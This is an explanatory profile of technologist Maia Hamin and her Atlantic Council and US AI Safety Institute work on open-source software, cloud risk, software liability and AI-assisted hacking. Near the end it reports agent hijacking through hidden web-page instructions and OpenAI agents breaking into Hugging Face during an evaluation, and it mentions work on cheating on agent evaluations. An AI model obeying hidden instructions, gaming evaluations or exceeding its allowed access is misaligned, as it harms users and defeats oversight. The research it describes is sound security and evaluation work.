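# Maia Hamin: from the Atlantic Council's Cyber Statecraft Initiative to the US AI Safety Institute

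## Who is Maia Hamin, and how did the career unfold?

Maia Hamin is an American technologist who works on the security of software and artificial intelligence (AI). Hamin began as a software engineer and held a technology fellowship in the US Senate in 2022. Hamin then wrote policy papers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank on international affairs, before joining the US government's institute for testing AI models. The Atlantic Council papers cover open-source software, cloud computing, the liability of software makers and the use of AI in hacking. The government research is mostly about the security and testing of AI agents. Hamin wrote almost all of this work with co-authors, and much of it was published under an institution's name.

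Hamin's employers have published short biographies that give the order of the jobs but no years, so most of the dates have to come from bylines and official web pages.

### Princeton, Palantir and the Senate

Hamin earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Princeton University. The Atlantic Council's staff biography, *Maia Hamin*, mentions undergraduate research in cognitive science and machine learning, and a humour magazine "of ill repute" that Hamin ran.

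Hamin then worked as a software engineer at Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to governments and businesses. Hamin's team, Privacy and Civil Liberties, built products that put privacy and data-security protections into effect for public and private clients, so Hamin had experience building safeguards before advising anyone on them. The work was "full-stack", covering both the screens a user sees and the servers and databases behind them. In this kind of software, a protection is usually a feature, such as a rule about who may open a record or a log of everyone who has opened it.

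In 2022 Hamin became a Congressional Innovation Fellow with TechCongress, a programme that places technologists with members of Congress and congressional committees. Few of these offices have much technical expertise. Fellows join the staff for a fixed term and do the same work as other policy staff, which can include commenting on draft bills, preparing questions for a hearing or explaining a technology to colleagues who advise the member.

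Hamin's placement was with Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon with a long record on surveillance and privacy. According to the Atlantic Council biography, Hamin worked on legislation and oversight in cybersecurity, privacy, AI and internet governance. In Congress, oversight means questioning federal agencies and companies about their conduct. The biography names no bill or inquiry, so there is no basis for crediting Hamin with any particular law or letter from Wyden's office.

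### The fellowship essay

Hamin's most personal statement about technology policy, in *Meet the 2022 Fellows*, dates from the start of that fellowship. Hamin compares technology policy to science fiction, which is nominally about spaceships and androids but mostly about how people and institutions react to them. In Hamin's view, a dispute about privacy depends partly on what companies and governments can learn about a person, which is a technical matter, and partly on which institutions people trust with the information. A dispute about algorithms that help make decisions about people requires someone who understands the competing mathematical measures of fairness. It also requires acknowledging that data from an unequal society reflects that inequality.

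Hamin concludes from this that technologists should make sure the public and its representatives have an accurate picture of the trade-offs, rather than answer the old questions about rights, trust and power "on everyone's behalf". The essay also criticizes "motivated actors" who use confusion and false dichotomies to keep people from discussing how a technology is designed.

Hamin works through the example of end-to-end encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them. Hamin asks whether society should adopt it if that means police can never obtain the messages, even with a warrant, and then splits the problem in two.

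Hamin first asks the technical question of why this kind of encryption shuts out the police. (The company that carries the messages does not hold the keys, so a warrant served on the company yields only scrambled text.) The other technical questions are what security this encryption offers that other systems lack, whether there is a middle ground, and whether anyone could design access for investigators that nobody could later use for censorship or surveillance. Hamin then turns to questions of value: how to weigh security and law enforcement against privacy, who suffers from a lack of each, and whether the answers would change under a different government or legal system.

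Hamin does not say which side should win, and the essay is not evidence of a position on encryption. The procedure Hamin offers has a weakness, because choosing which technical questions to ask already involves a judgement about what matters. An engineer who first asks whether an access system could become a surveillance tool will brief a senator differently from one who first asks how many investigations fail because messages are unreadable, even if both report only facts. Technical answers can also come close to settling the matter. If nobody can build a safe means of access, the senator has no middle ground and faces a much starker choice.

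Hamin partly addresses this difficulty in the essay. She calls technical expertise "an essential half" of technology policy and says the other half is careful thought about collective values and goals. On that reading, technologists may think about values as hard as anyone but should not decide for everybody else. That rule is reasonable for a Senate adviser, whose employer has to answer to voters, but it fits a think tank less well, because think tanks exist to make recommendations.

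### The Cyber Statecraft Initiative

Hamin next moved to the Atlantic Council, a think tank, probably in late 2022 or the first weeks of 2023, since the fellowship was in 2022 and the earliest Council publication listed in *Maia Hamin*, a biography on the site of the Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, is a February 2023 report on open-source software. In March 2023, Hamin and four other named authors published a marked-up commentary on the National Cybersecurity Strategy, which the White House had released on 2 March.

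Hamin was an associate director at the Cyber Statecraft Initiative, the Atlantic Council's programme on cybersecurity policy. The Council's *Cyber Statecraft Initiative* page describes work on rivalry between states and other groups online, the security of the internet and computing systems, and the safety of computer-controlled machinery. Most of its output is reports and shorter briefs for policymakers, including recent ones on the commercial spyware market and on technology companies' decisions about supporting Ukraine during the war. The Initiative also runs the Cyber 9/12 Strategy Challenge, a competition in which students work through a simulated cyber crisis in front of judges. It has no official powers, so its proposals take effect only if a legislator, an agency or a company adopts them.

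Within the Initiative, Hamin belonged to the group working on "systems security". Hamin's contributor biography on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, says that Hamin led the work on technologies "with systemic security impacts", such as cloud computing and AI. A risk is systemic in this sense when many organisations depend on the same component, so that one failure affects them all. Open-source software and cloud computing both raise this concern, because thousands of products may contain the same piece of code and thousands of organisations may rent computers from the same company.

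Trey Herr, the Initiative's senior director, is one of Hamin's two most frequent co-authors from these years. According to SC Media's *Trey Herr*, Herr is also an assistant professor of global security and policy at American University. Herr previously worked on cybersecurity policy at Microsoft as a senior security strategist and held fellowships connected with Harvard's Kennedy School and Stanford's Hoover Institution. Herr has a doctorate in political science and a first degree in political science and musical theatre, whereas Hamin came to their joint papers from engineering.

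The other is Stewart Scott, a colleague and the first-named author of the February 2023 report on open-source software, written with Sara Ann Brackett, Herr and Hamin. A year later Hamin and Scott wrote *Hacking with AI*, which an older version of the DFRLab biography lists as a paper by them alone. In the same month Scott, Hamin, Herr and Alphaeus Hanson published a paper, also listed by DFRLab, on the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel set up to learn from serious cyber incidents. Scott's expertise, judging by these papers, is in policy for widely shared software and in how governments learn from security failures. Brackett, who also worked with Hamin and Herr on software liability, has since written about cloud security for the Initiative.

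Hamin sometimes wrote alone. A June 2023 article, *Who's Afraid of the SEC?*, discussed a plan by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, to make companies disclose cyber incidents quickly and publicly. According to the summary on DFRLab, the rules could benefit investors and cybersecurity more broadly. Solo articles like this one are stronger evidence of Hamin's own opinions than a report with four authors.

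### The move to government

Hamin next went to the US AI Safety Institute. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and publishes mostly voluntary technical guidance. According to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a partly machine-written wiki page, the institute was established in 2023 with an initial budget of $10 million, had no direct regulatory authority, and signed agreements with the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024.

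NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* names AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as the institute's head of AI safety and Adam Russell as its chief vision officer. In November 2024 the institute began chairing a taskforce on testing AI for national security risks, with members from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health.

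Hamin initially went there on leave from the Atlantic Council's Cyber Statecraft Initiative, on an assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, according to an undated DFRLab biography. The 1970 law lets federal agencies borrow people from state and local governments, universities and certain nonprofit organisations for up to two years, and the agency may extend an assignment for two more. The arrangement suits a new government body that needs specialists quickly, and it leaves the specialist a job to return to.

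No public source gives the day the assignment began, but it was between February 2024 and March 2025. The older DFRLab biography still describes Hamin as working at the Council, and the newest publication listed beside it dates from February 2024. Hamin's first entry in NIST's *Search Publications by* listing is a report on the terminology of attacks on machine-learning systems, dated 24 March 2025. A NIST report of that kind normally takes months to draft and review, so 2024 is the more likely year.

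Hamin's leave from the Atlantic Council later became permanent. The council's current biography lists Hamin as a "Former Associate Director" and does not include a new employer. The NIST listing has "Fed" after Hamin's name, the agency's label for federal employees, so Hamin may have moved from the temporary assignment to a regular government post. The label does not prove this, since an agency can also put a person on its payroll for the length of a temporary assignment.

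### Three names for one institute

The institute changed its name while Hamin worked there. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, who had succeeded Raimondo as commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, called the change a rebranding and noted that it dropped the word "safety". Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". He also said the centre would keep commercial AI systems secure.

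Much of the work continued. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* says that the Secretary "re-established" the institute, and that the national security taskforce kept growing under the new name and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. Work on the security of AI systems, Hamin's field, also continued.

A model evaluation is a structured test of how well an AI model performs a kind of task, which lets people compare models and decide how to use them. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, over many steps to complete a task. Hamin and Edelman explain in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that an agent evaluation tests whether a model can use tools, see what happens and try again until it solves a problem, such as finding a bug in a program. In a January request for public comment, NIST (2026)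 stressed that agents can act on real-world systems without supervision at each step, and warned that attackers may be able to hijack them.

Hamin's co-author Benjamin Edelman is the institute's Agent Security Lead, according to NIST's *Benjamin Edelman (Fed)* (2024). The Agent Security team carries out authorized attacks on AI agents to find their weaknesses, and writes guidance on building and using them securely. Hamin's government publications are in that field, which suggests, but does not prove, a place on Edelman's team.

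The institute got its third name in the autumn of 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), whose headline proclaimed the "Era of Super Intelligence", announced on 29 September that President Trump had signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence". By the next day the institute's recruitment page was using the new vocabulary. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the new name in full. Researchers generally reserve the word "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but the institute's pages use "SI" for the same commercial products that they previously called AI.

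The mission on that page includes voluntary agreements with developers, tests for dangerous capabilities in areas such as hacking and chemical weapons, and a search for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems. The institute is also meant to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes a research unit that reports directly to NIST's director, has offices in Washington and San Francisco, and works "as a startup within government". None of its six teams was hiring at the end of September.

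It is unclear whether Hamin still worked there by then. A NIST page last updated on 2 December 2025 gave Hamin and Edelman as the contacts for questions about cheating on evaluations (NIST, 2025). The latest dated evidence is a summary of the public's answers to the January request about agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) has a web page that NIST created on 18 May 2026. The institute's website still displayed the post on cheating after the September renaming, but an old post is weak evidence of where its author now works.

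## What did Hamin and colleagues propose for open-source software, cloud computing and software liability?

Between February 2023 and January 2024, Hamin co-wrote three long Atlantic Council reports about who should be responsible for the security of software and computing. The reports on open-source software and cloud computing deal with systemic risk, and the report on software liability deals with companies that sell insecure products. Each report had at least four contributors, and Hamin is listed first only on the liability report.

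### Open-source software

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, use and change. A programmer who needs a common function, such as keeping a log of what a program does, will usually take a free component instead of writing one. That component may contain other free components, and another company may build the finished program into its own product. In this way, code maintained by one or two volunteers can end up in thousands of products whose makers have never heard of it. *Avoiding the success trap* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey by the company Synopsys in which 97 percent of codebases contained some open-source code. Sara Ann Brackett was then an undergraduate at Duke University and a research assistant at the Cyber Statecraft Initiative.

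Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to keep logs. In December 2021 a flaw in it, called Log4Shell, became public. An attacker could take over a computer by getting Log4j to record a specially written line of text, for example by typing the line into a login form. Many organisations could not repair the flaw quickly because they did not know whether they had Log4j. According to security company figures cited by Scott and colleagues, about 60 percent of uses were indirect, meaning that another component had brought Log4j in. About 30 percent of copies still lacked the repair in March 2022.

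Hamin and colleagues see an economic problem in open-source software, and do not consider its code less secure than code that companies keep secret. A component may be worth a great deal to the companies that use it, but because it is free, little of that value returns to the people who maintain it. Funding tends to come after a disaster, with no promise that it will continue. A 2019 study by the company Tidelift found that 10 to 20 percent of commonly used packages had no active maintainer.

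Nadia Eghbal had compared open-source code to roads and bridges in a 2016 report for the Ford Foundation. Most roads are free to use, and their upkeep attracts little attention until a bridge collapses. Code doesn't wear out like asphalt, but somebody has to keep updating it as security practices and the programs around it change.

Scott and colleagues added comparisons with water and finance. A utility that takes water from a river has to make it fit to drink, and a company that puts a volunteer's code into a hospital system should likewise check that the code is good enough for a hospital. Open-source licences usually offer the code "as is", without a warranty. Software can also hide risk, as bundles of mortgages did before the 2008 crisis. Investors lacked an accurate picture of the loans inside the bundles, and software buyers often have no list of the components in a product.

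On this view, the heaviest users, mainly large technology companies, should contribute the most money for upkeep, and governments should fill the gaps. The authors also surveyed people who work with open-source software. Of the 46 who answered, 29 wanted technology vendors or industry as a whole to take more responsibility for security, eight chose government and two chose the developers. Since more than 2,000 people could have answered, the survey is weak evidence of what the wider community thinks.

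Three of the report's seven recommendations concern how organisations use open-source code. The federal government would set up offices to manage its own use, and NIST would write a guide to good practice for agencies to consult when choosing suppliers. Experienced companies and nonprofits would write a standard to help smaller firms contribute. Hamin and colleagues also wanted a new Office of Digital Systemic Risk Management inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect critical infrastructure. The office would look for components whose failure would do the most damage and could later rehearse such failures. Hamin and colleagues acknowledge that a list of critical components would also help attackers.

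The remaining recommendations are about resources. A fund of up to tens of millions of dollars would pay for urgent repairs, and an "OSS Trust" of hundreds of millions would support long-term maintenance. Companies could also "adopt" an abandoned package, much as American volunteers adopt a stretch of highway to keep it clean. Hamin and colleagues wanted the Linux Foundation and similar groups to distribute much of the public money. The Open Source Security Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, helped pay for the report. They disclosed this funding, but it is a reason to look for independent support for that part of the plan.

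The Trust would draw on money from Congress and a small portion of corporate taxes. This fits poorly with the principle that the heaviest users should pay most, because a company's tax bill depends on its profits and not on how much open-source code it uses. But Hamin and colleagues had a reason to avoid a charge on use, since they did not want to discourage the use of open-source software. Fuel taxes help pay for American highways, but they also discourage driving. The group suggested tax credits for companies that contribute.

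Some developers feared that public money would bring regulation or lawsuits. Hamin and her colleagues replied that governments should protect volunteers from liability. White House officials were already discussing this protection when the report came out, so the report cannot be credited with the idea.

The proposed risk office would have relied partly on software bills of materials, which list the components in a product. In January 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) let each federal agency decide whether to ask suppliers for these lists, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026). The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which authorities will enforce from 2027, will put more responsibility on manufacturers by requiring them to build security into digital products and provide a way to report flaws,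 according to the Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (2026).

### Cloud computing

A cloud provider rents out computing power and storage over the internet, so a hospital or bank does not have to run its own data centre. In *Critical infrastructure and the cloud* (2023), Tianjiu Zuo, Justin Sherman, Hamin and Scott examined how five American sectors used these services: healthcare, transport and logistics, energy, defence and finance. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had more than 65 percent of the world market at the time.

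Hamin and colleagues do not want organisations to leave the cloud. A large provider may well protect data better than a small hospital can. But separate data centres usually fail separately, while customers of one provider share login systems, management tools and processors, so one fault can reach all of them. Hamin and colleagues call this "compounded dependence".

They illustrate it with an Amazon outage on 25 November 2020. Amazon added capacity to Kinesis, a service that takes in streams of data, and the change overloaded the operating system on Kinesis's servers. Amazon's monitoring and login services depended on Kinesis, so they began to fail too. Amazon had trouble telling customers what was happening because its status page relied on the login service. The outage interrupted services at the Washington Post, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and New York's transit authority.

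A backup within the same provider does not always help. Netflix had paid to spread its traffic over several Amazon data centres, but it still went down in 2012 when a storm cut the power to one of them, because the system for redirecting traffic also broke.

Customers also can see little of what they are renting, a problem that Zuo and colleagues call "delegated control and visibility". Some financial institutions told the US Treasury that they learned how many data centres they relied on only when something went wrong. A provider may also rent services from other companies, and may not know all of its own dependencies.

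The outages that Hamin and her colleagues describe mostly interrupted websites and consumer services, so they are better evidence of how failures spread than of what a failure would do to a hospital or power company. The Treasury had found that more than 90 percent of banks kept some data or processes in the cloud, but only 24 percent of North American banks had begun to move critical work there. Hamin and her colleagues acknowledge that nobody has good figures, and most of their proposals are ways to get them.

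They recommended a "cloud management office" in each federal agency that oversees a critical sector. Each office would first survey its sector to learn which essential work depends on the cloud, which providers do that work and whether a usable backup exists. It would then look for gaps in the existing reporting rules. Strict requirements would apply only to the most critical systems. For example, a hospital might have to report where it runs its patient monitoring, but not which email program its staff use.

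Sector offices would still miss a fault that affects banks and hospitals at the same time. Hamin and her colleagues therefore asked Congress to convene a task force to design an oversight body for the cloud as a whole, and suggested placing it within CISA. Hamin told the news site The Record that government policy still assessed "the security of a cloud product, not the underlying infrastructure".

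Providers may object that their system designs are trade secrets and that reporting is a burden, but Zuo and colleagues replied that only the providers can supply the information and that an oversight body could keep it confidential. Regulators could collect it under their existing powers, or Congress could grant new ones. Regulators could also make customers demand the information in their contracts, but Zuo and colleagues thought that providers would be even less willing to share secrets through a customer. These measures would not prevent an outage by themselves, but a regulator that knows which login system half a sector relies on can ask how the provider tests it.

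US policy has since moved away from new duties for companies. The White House strategy of March 2026 omits mandatory security requirements for critical infrastructure, according to *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The strategy also drops a 2023 proposal to make cloud providers check who their customers are, which was meant to stop hackers from renting servers, not to prevent outages. In the EU, the NIS2 Directive has expanded cybersecurity duties in 18 critical sectors, according to the Atlantic Council.

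### Software liability

Software makers in the United States usually pay little when their products let attackers in. In March 2023 the White House proposed shifting more of the cost onto them, which revived a debate almost as old as commercial software. In *Design questions in the software liability debate*, Hamin, Brackett and colleagues (2024) set out the choices that lawmakers would have to make, without drafting a law or endorsing one model. They surveyed 123 articles published between 1967 and 2023 to see where scholars agreed. Andy Kotz, a recent Duke graduate, also contributed.

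A hypothetical case shows why the choices matter. A company sells appointment software to medical clinics. The software includes a free document-upload component written by a volunteer. Someone finds a flaw in the component, and the company sends its customers a patch, an update that fixes the flaw. One clinic does not install it. Six weeks later, criminals use the flaw to lock the clinic's files and demand a ransom. The clinic closes for four days and loses $200,000.

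**The standard of care.** Under strict liability, the company would have to pay if a defect in its product caused the loss, however careful it had been. Under a negligence standard, the clinic would also have to show that the company had failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by never checking the component for known flaws. Scholars have debated these options for decades without settling on either. Alternatively, a regulator could list required practices and fine a company that ignored them, even if no criminal ever attacked a clinic. With a precise list, companies know what they must do, but the list goes out of date, and a company can follow it and still design a bad product. If the law requires only "reasonable" security, companies may wait years for the courts to decide what that means.

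In many states, the "economic loss doctrine" prevents buyers from using product liability to recover purely financial losses beyond what their contract allows, and software contracts usually exclude most liability. The clinic's $200,000 loss is purely financial. Most of the articles that address the question recommend counting both financial and physical harm.

If releasing a patch always ended a software company's responsibility for a flaw, companies could sell poor code and leave their customers to install endless updates, which small clinics are badly placed to do. But customers would have less reason to install patches if releasing one did nothing to reduce the company's responsibility. A law could set a deadline, say 30 days, after which a clinic that hadn't installed the patch would share the blame. Some scholars would make the company pay its customers' costs of installing patches.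 Hamin, Brackett and colleagues considered the whole problem underexplored.

If customers can sue, the clinic may recover its money, but if only a government agency can act, the clinic may get nothing even if the company pays a fine. Congress could allow both, and the right choice depends on the law's purpose. Agency enforcement suits a law meant to improve security because an agency can act before anyone is harmed. A law meant to compensate victims has to give them a way to claim.

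In 2023 the White House favoured a "safe harbour", which would protect a software company from paying damages if it could prove that it had followed a defined set of secure practices. One candidate for that set is NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, which covers steps such as evaluating outside components and investigating reports of flaws. A safe harbour gives companies certainty, but a company that has met the standard has no further legal reason to improve, and some victims are left without compensation. Another difficulty, according to Hamin, Herr and Scott (2023) in *Three Questions on Software Liability*, is that the same flaw does far more damage in a hospital than in a home office, and a maker may not know where customers will use its product.

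**Open-source developers.** Hamin and colleagues would not let the clinic sue the volunteer. Only nine of the 123 articles mentioned open-source developers, and none supported making them liable. The threat of a lawsuit could drive volunteers away and discourage others from contributing security fixes. A component may also have hundreds of contributors, which makes it hard to decide whom to blame. The law could instead require the appointment company to vet the free code it uses, which would also give the company a reason to help maintain that code.

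The survey is better evidence of which questions scholars have neglected than of which answers are right. The authors warn that their selection and scoring of articles were partly subjective. Some of their comparisons also have a problem with the totals. For instance, they report that 16 of 41 articles with the goal of better security endorsed product liability, against 13 of 130 others, but those groups add up to 171, the size of the collection before they removed 48 articles. With 82 articles in the comparison group instead of 130, the gap would be smaller but still wide.

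Hamin, Herr and Scott took seriously the argument, often made by critics of liability, that it would slow innovation by making companies take fewer risks. They suggested weighing the security benefit of each required practice against its cost, but admitted that the data for this hardly exist, and asked whether current security might already be close to the best available for the money. They also doubted that penalties alone would work. After a 2021 breach that affected 76.6 million customers, the phone company T-Mobile agreed to pay $350 million and spend another $150 million on security, yet it suffered two more breaches in the first half of 2023.

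An article on Lawfare warns that liability could bankrupt software makers. Every customer receives the same code, so one faulty update can cause losses within hours that exceed the maker's annual revenue. The liability report's options include exempting small firms and tying fines to revenue. Either could reduce this risk, although limiting fines would not limit what customers can claim in court. In SC Media's *Software liability*, Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, warned that people could exploit a badly designed liability system for money and target good companies along with bad ones. A clear safe harbour would answer part of that objection. NYU's *Bugs in the Software Liability Debate* (2023) describes the reaction of software trade groups to the White House proposal as "surprisingly muted".

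The United States has not followed the course the White House set in 2023. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the March 2026 strategy contains no plan to impose new liability on American companies. In January 2026 OMB also stopped requiring federal agencies to obtain statements from software suppliers confirming that the suppliers follow secure development practices. OMB called the process "unproven and burdensome", according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). Lipner disagreed on behalf of the industry body SAFECode in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* (2026). SAFECode had not found the statement especially burdensome and mainly regretted that it covered only part of NIST's framework.

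The EU has gone further in holding companies responsible. The Cyber Resilience Act lets authorities fine a company up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its annual sales, whichever is greater. The EU's Product Liability Directive adds strict liability for defective products and defines "product" broadly, according to Teplinsky's *Dancing on the Third Rail* (2025).

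## What did Hamin's Atlantic Council papers say about AI and hacking?

In 2024 Hamin co-wrote two papers on how generative AI affects computer security. In *Hacking with AI*, Hamin and Scott (2024) examined what it could do for an attacker. Six months later, in *AI in cyber and software security*, Hamin, Lin and Herr (2024) asked what determines whether AI is more useful to attackers or defenders.

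According to an author's note in the second paper, Hamin contributed to it before going on assignment at the institute, and the paper does not give the institute's views. Hamin was already on assignment when the paper came out on 19 August 2024, so the assignment began in the six months between the two papers.

### Dividing up the question

Hacking involves several activities, and AI may help with only some of them. Hamin and Scott took the 14 steps in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods, and merged them into five stages. An attacker gathers information about a target, then gains access by deceiving a person or exploiting a flaw in software. Once inside, the attacker tries to get more privileges and reach other machines, and then steals files, locks them for ransom or does other damage. The fifth stage, avoiding detection, can continue throughout the attack.

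For each stage, Hamin and Scott asked whether AI makes skilled attackers, such as state hackers, more capable, and whether it lets less skilled people attempt something new or attack more targets. Better state hackers would threaten the most sensitive systems, while large numbers of less skilled criminals would mostly threaten ordinary organisations. Hamin and Scott doubted that ordinary organisations could cope with many more attacks.

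Their answers for the AI of early 2024 were as follows:

| Stage | Does AI improve skilled attackers? | Does AI add unskilled attackers or help them do more? | Risk if AI improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Maybe | Yes | Medium |
| Gaining access by deceiving people | Yes | Yes | High |
| Gaining access by finding software flaws | No, but likely to change | No | High |
| Gaining privileges and reaching other machines | No | Maybe, limited by reliability | Medium |
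| Theft, ransom or other damage | No | Maybe, limited by reliability | Medium |
| Avoiding detection | No, but likely to change | No | High |

The last column combines the likelihood of a large improvement with the harm it would do. Better information-gathering was very likely but would do little harm, so it got a medium risk rating. Finding software flaws got a higher rating because an improvement there, though less likely, would do much more damage.

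Most of the evidence came from published studies, company reports and security researchers' accounts. Hamin and Scott dismissed some of it, including a 2023 test that purported to show ChatGPT could supply technical details about an organisation's website, because the tester had not checked whether the details were true. They also compared their answers with a January 2024 report from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and the conclusions were largely the same. This adds only modest support, because the public version of the British report includes little of the reasoning behind it.

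### An experiment with four beginners

Hamin and Scott also ran a week-long experiment in June 2023. Four people, three of whom had never written code, solved online puzzles that teach legal security testing. For each level they used either ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, or Google and other web pages. One of the four was Sara Ann Brackett, who had co-written work with Hamin about open-source software.

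ChatGPT saved time when a participant needed a single command and knew what to ask for. It did worse on open-ended problems, and beginners could not tell when it was wrong. One of its answers had 25 of 30 characters right, with the mistakes in the middle, where a quick check of the beginning and end would miss them. Another participant lost more than an hour to a wrong answer. That participant called ChatGPT's approachability "a false comfort", because people who see conflicting search results at least learn to distrust what they find.

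Hamin and Scott concluded that ChatGPT was not ready to guide a novice through an attack. Four people are too few to measure anything precisely, and although they recorded how long each level took, they present the results as observations and quotations. They suggested repeating the experiment with newer models. GPT-3.5 is now so outdated that the result has little bearing on what a beginner could do in 2026. Comparing a model with a search engine is still a good idea, since the model gives a hacker little extra help if they could find the same information as quickly on Google.

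### One stage in detail

If a hospital's head of security asks whether AI will help criminals deceive the staff, "yes" is correct but doesn't tell the hospital what to prepare for.

In two studies that Hamin and Scott cite, AI-written phishing emails, which trick people into giving up a password or opening a harmful file, drew fewer clicks than emails written by people skilled at phishing. A skilled group therefore had little to gain from AI-written email. A criminal who writes poorly in the hospital's language, or who wants to send thousands of personalised messages, might gain more. Skilled groups can benefit from faked voices and video, which they can use to imitate a particular manager. Criminals had already impersonated the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on video calls. The "yes" for skilled attackers in the table comes from these fakes.

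So the hospital should expect more phishing, from more people, and should not treat a familiar voice as proof of identity. A regulator would achieve little by ordering AI companies to stop their models from writing phishing emails. A good phishing email can look just like a marketing email, and a model that refused to write either would be useless to honest businesses that want marketing emails. Hamin and Scott thought it might work better for email and video services to warn users about AI-generated content.

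The studies of phishing emails tested models from 2023 or earlier, so their results may not hold for later ones. If they don't, the method shows which answer to revise. If AI-written emails become as persuasive as an expert's, skilled attackers will benefit too, but it will still be hard to tell phishing from marketing.

### Software flaws and autonomous attacks

Hamin and Scott had good reason in early 2024 to say that AI did not help attackers find new software flaws. In a 2021 study, OpenAI's code-writing model Codex did worse than even basic tools that scan code for errors. In 2023, GPT-3.5 was hardly better at spotting flaws in Java code than a program that guessed based on how common each flaw was. OpenAI reported that its GPT-4 model was less effective than existing tools at finding new flaws.

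Hamin and Scott still expected this to change, partly because defenders wanted the same ability. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had begun a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws. *Frontier AI’s Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) reports that AI agents in the contest later found and patched previously unknown flaws. So their forecast was right, and their "no" was out of date by April 2025, about 14 months after they published it.

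The contest was meant to help defenders, but a system that finds flaws can also help attackers. Hamin had raised this problem in October 2023, in a signed comment for the Atlantic Council's *What does Biden’s new executive order mean for the future of AI*. Hamin admired the White House's plan to build AI that finds and fixes flaws, but wondered how it would manage the risks of systems "custom-built to hunt for vulnerabilities". Hamin also hoped the tools would lead companies to release secure software in the first place, rather than "endless patches".

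Hamin and Scott discussed autonomous agents separately because they could help at every stage of an attack. In a 2023 test of 27 models, GPT-4, the best, completed 42 percent of its command-line tasks and 29 percent of its web-browsing tasks. That might be good enough for gathering information, where failures matter little, but an attack with many steps needs much more reliability. Hamin and Scott found no evidence that a model could complete several stages of an attack by itself. They warned that a model with that ability would pose "extreme risk", since a single person could then run many attacks at once.

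This judgement is also out of date. The main reason for calm in 2024 was that agents were unreliable, which is no longer true of the strongest models. *AI for Cyber Defense*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, describes systems that can do parts of penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses) that used to require extensive human expertise. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation, according to an investigation by the independent evaluator METR.

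### What makes AI more useful to each side

In the second paper, Hamin, Lin and Herr shifted their focus from what AI could do at one moment to "drivers", which are features of AI or of how people use it that increase a benefit or a risk. This approach has stayed more relevant because a driver can stay the same while models improve.

For defenders, the first driver is how well AI performs the particular task. A tool that finds flaws is useful if it catches some that existing tools miss, and more useful if it raises few false alarms, because people then spend less time checking its results. It also has to fit into the programs that developers already use. A flaw is easier to fix when a warning appears as someone is writing the code than after release, when every customer has to be asked to install a patch. Price matters most to small businesses and the volunteers behind open-source software,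 who rarely have security staff. They also need education in how to set up a tool and avoid products that do less than advertised.

The same drivers apply when AI searches computer records for signs of an attack, though here a missed attack is probably worse than a false alarm. Reliability becomes more important if the AI also acts on what it finds. A mistaken recommendation to install a patch can be harmless if somebody checks it, but a system that installs patches across a company's network could shut the network down.

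For attackers, Hamin and colleagues name five drivers:

- convincing imitations of real people;
- skill at finding and exploiting new flaws;
- the ability to carry out a whole series of steps;
- connections to other tools, such as a program that runs the code a model writes;
- the removal of safeguards.

Tools can make a large difference even when the model stays the same. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, improved models' results on a security test by letting them use tools and make several attempts. The team still thought the models needed substantial progress before they would help researchers in their daily work.

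The security of AI-written code depends on both the model and the person using it. In a Stanford study, programmers who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one. On an encryption task, 3 percent of the assisted group produced a secure solution, compared with 22 percent of the others. Assisted programmers who trusted the AI less were more likely to write secure code, and the secure solutions contained more changes to the AI's suggestions. Hamin and colleagues accepted that assistants had probably improved since the study, but the danger they describe comes from programmers trusting the code more than they should, which does not depend on a particular model. They thought policymakers and the makers of these systems should ensure that the products deserve trust, rather than leave the problem to users.

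Trusting AI also becomes riskier as people give it more work. An AI agent with access to private files may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden on a web page, an attack now called agent hijacking. Hamin and colleagues compare the growing reliance on AI to the "Peter Principle", the idea that organisations promote people until they reach a job they cannot do. Companies may likewise keep giving AI more authority until it fails.

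Many drivers help both attackers and defenders. Governments cannot make AI better at finding flaws for defenders alone, and criminals can use cheap tools too. Hamin and colleagues thought the best policy might be to get defenders to adopt such tools before attackers do. They saw a few opportunities to favor defenders. Disclosure rules are fairly easy to justify because there are few legitimate reasons to imitate a real person without saying so. Better education and better ways to measure a model's reliability would mostly help honest users. Hamin and colleagues also suggested that AI makers bear more of the burden of safe use, much as in the earlier work on software liability.

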